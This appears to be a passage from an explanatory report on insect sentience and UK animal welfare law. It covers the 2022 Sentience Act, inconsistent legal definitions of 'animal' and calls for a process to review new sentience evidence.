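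Defenders of the framework also point out that chickens have some legal protection, yet farmers still keep them in huge numbers at very high densities. Similar protection for insects would therefore be unlikely to ruin insect farmers. This answers the objection about cost, but a standard modelled on the treatment of chickens might leave most of the insects' possible suffering in place.

The label "sentience candidate" covers both a chimpanzee and a fruit fly, and it was never meant to settle how much either matters. A sceptic could still say that the category is too wide to guide anyone. Politicians and journalists will probably take the label to mean "probably sentient", and panels of citizens will have to resist doing the same. The panels might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss flies because they find them disgusting.

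### British law

Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers all vertebrates other than humans, all cephalopods and all decapods. Unlike Birch's list of candidates, it includes nautiluses and the prawns that he treats as investigation priorities, but excludes insects.

The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has paid proper attention to how a policy affects animals' welfare. The minister then has three months from the report's publication, not counting parliamentary breaks, to respond in Parliament. The Act does not make it a crime to hurt the animals it covers. The criminal offences are in older laws with different definitions of "animal". The committee's letter of 8 January 2026, *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*, compares them.

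| Law | Octopuses | Crabs and lobsters | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 (cruelty and duty of care) | No | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | No | No |
| Zoo Licensing Act 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Veterinary Medicines Regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes (the definition mentions bees by name) |

A British laboratory could therefore repeat the electric-shock experiments on hermit crabs today without a project licence, an ethical review or training for the crabs' keepers. The committee calls such discrepancies scientifically unjustifiable and wants the main welfare laws to adopt the 2022 definition. Even experts find the rules confusing. The version of the letter sent to MPs in February said that the regulations on killing animals did not cover cephalopods and decapods. The version updated in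 April says that those regulations do refer to invertebrates, but that there is no guidance on how to kill them humanely.

The committee also recommends "clear processes" for reviewing new evidence of sentience, and mentions the growing discussion of some insects and arachnids. The government has no duty to respond. When the committee's chair sent Meredith and Hawkins's opinion to the MPs, he explained that it was not the kind of formal report that requires a response.

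Ministers can add animals to the 2022 Act. While it was still a bill, someone asked the government to include all invertebrates, and the government replied that a minister could add particular ones later, according to Parallel Parliament. According to the *Commentary on provisions of Act*, a minister who concludes that a type of invertebrate is sentient may add it if both Houses of Parliament approve. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 gives ministers a similar power, which they may use only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can experience pain or suffering. Both tests depend on whether the animal is sentient. Birch developed his framework because nobody can determine this for a fly, and neither law mentions a realistic possibility of sentience.

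Nobody has the job of deciding when to use these powers. The Animal Sentience Committee considers how policies affect animals that the law already recognises, and defining sentience is outside its remit. Andrew Crump and Walter Veit were among 126 academics and professionals who sent an open letter to two ministers at the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs on 26 November 2026. Veit's *Open Letter to the UK Government* (2026) reproduces it. The signatories want the older laws to protect every animal that the 2022 Act recognises, and a clear, standing process for deciding when new evidence should trigger a formal review.

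They don't propose a particular trigger. If meeting five of the eight criteria had triggered a review, flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites would have qualified in 2022, and bees, wasps and ants arguably in 2024. A fixed trigger would prevent ministers from ignoring an inconvenient result, but it would also have all the problems of counting criteria. A review every few years, with freedom to depart from the count for stated reasons, would probably work better.

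Ministers do not appear to have replied publicly by early December, and their earlier answers suggest that they are in no hurry. In *Shellfish* (2026), a parliamentary answer from March, the minister Angela Eagle wrote that the government was still gathering evidence and had not decided whether to add decapods to the Animal Welfare Act. She pointed to a review planned by a different advisory body, the Animal Welfare Committee. In November, the Animal Welfare Committee (2026) still listed that review among projects to begin later. Eagle wrote in April that the government had "no immediate plans" for further legislation on animal sentience but would keep the law under review.

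In April another minister, Mary Creagh, confirmed that insects do count as farmed animals under the rules on animal by-products, so farms may not feed them catering waste. The ban has nothing to do with the insects' welfare, and it prevents some of the recycling that insect farmers promise.

The Animal Welfare Act excludes larval forms, according to the Animal Sentience Committee's summary, so adding insects to the Act would not by itself change how a farm kills its ten million larvae. Ministers would also have to change the rule on life stages.
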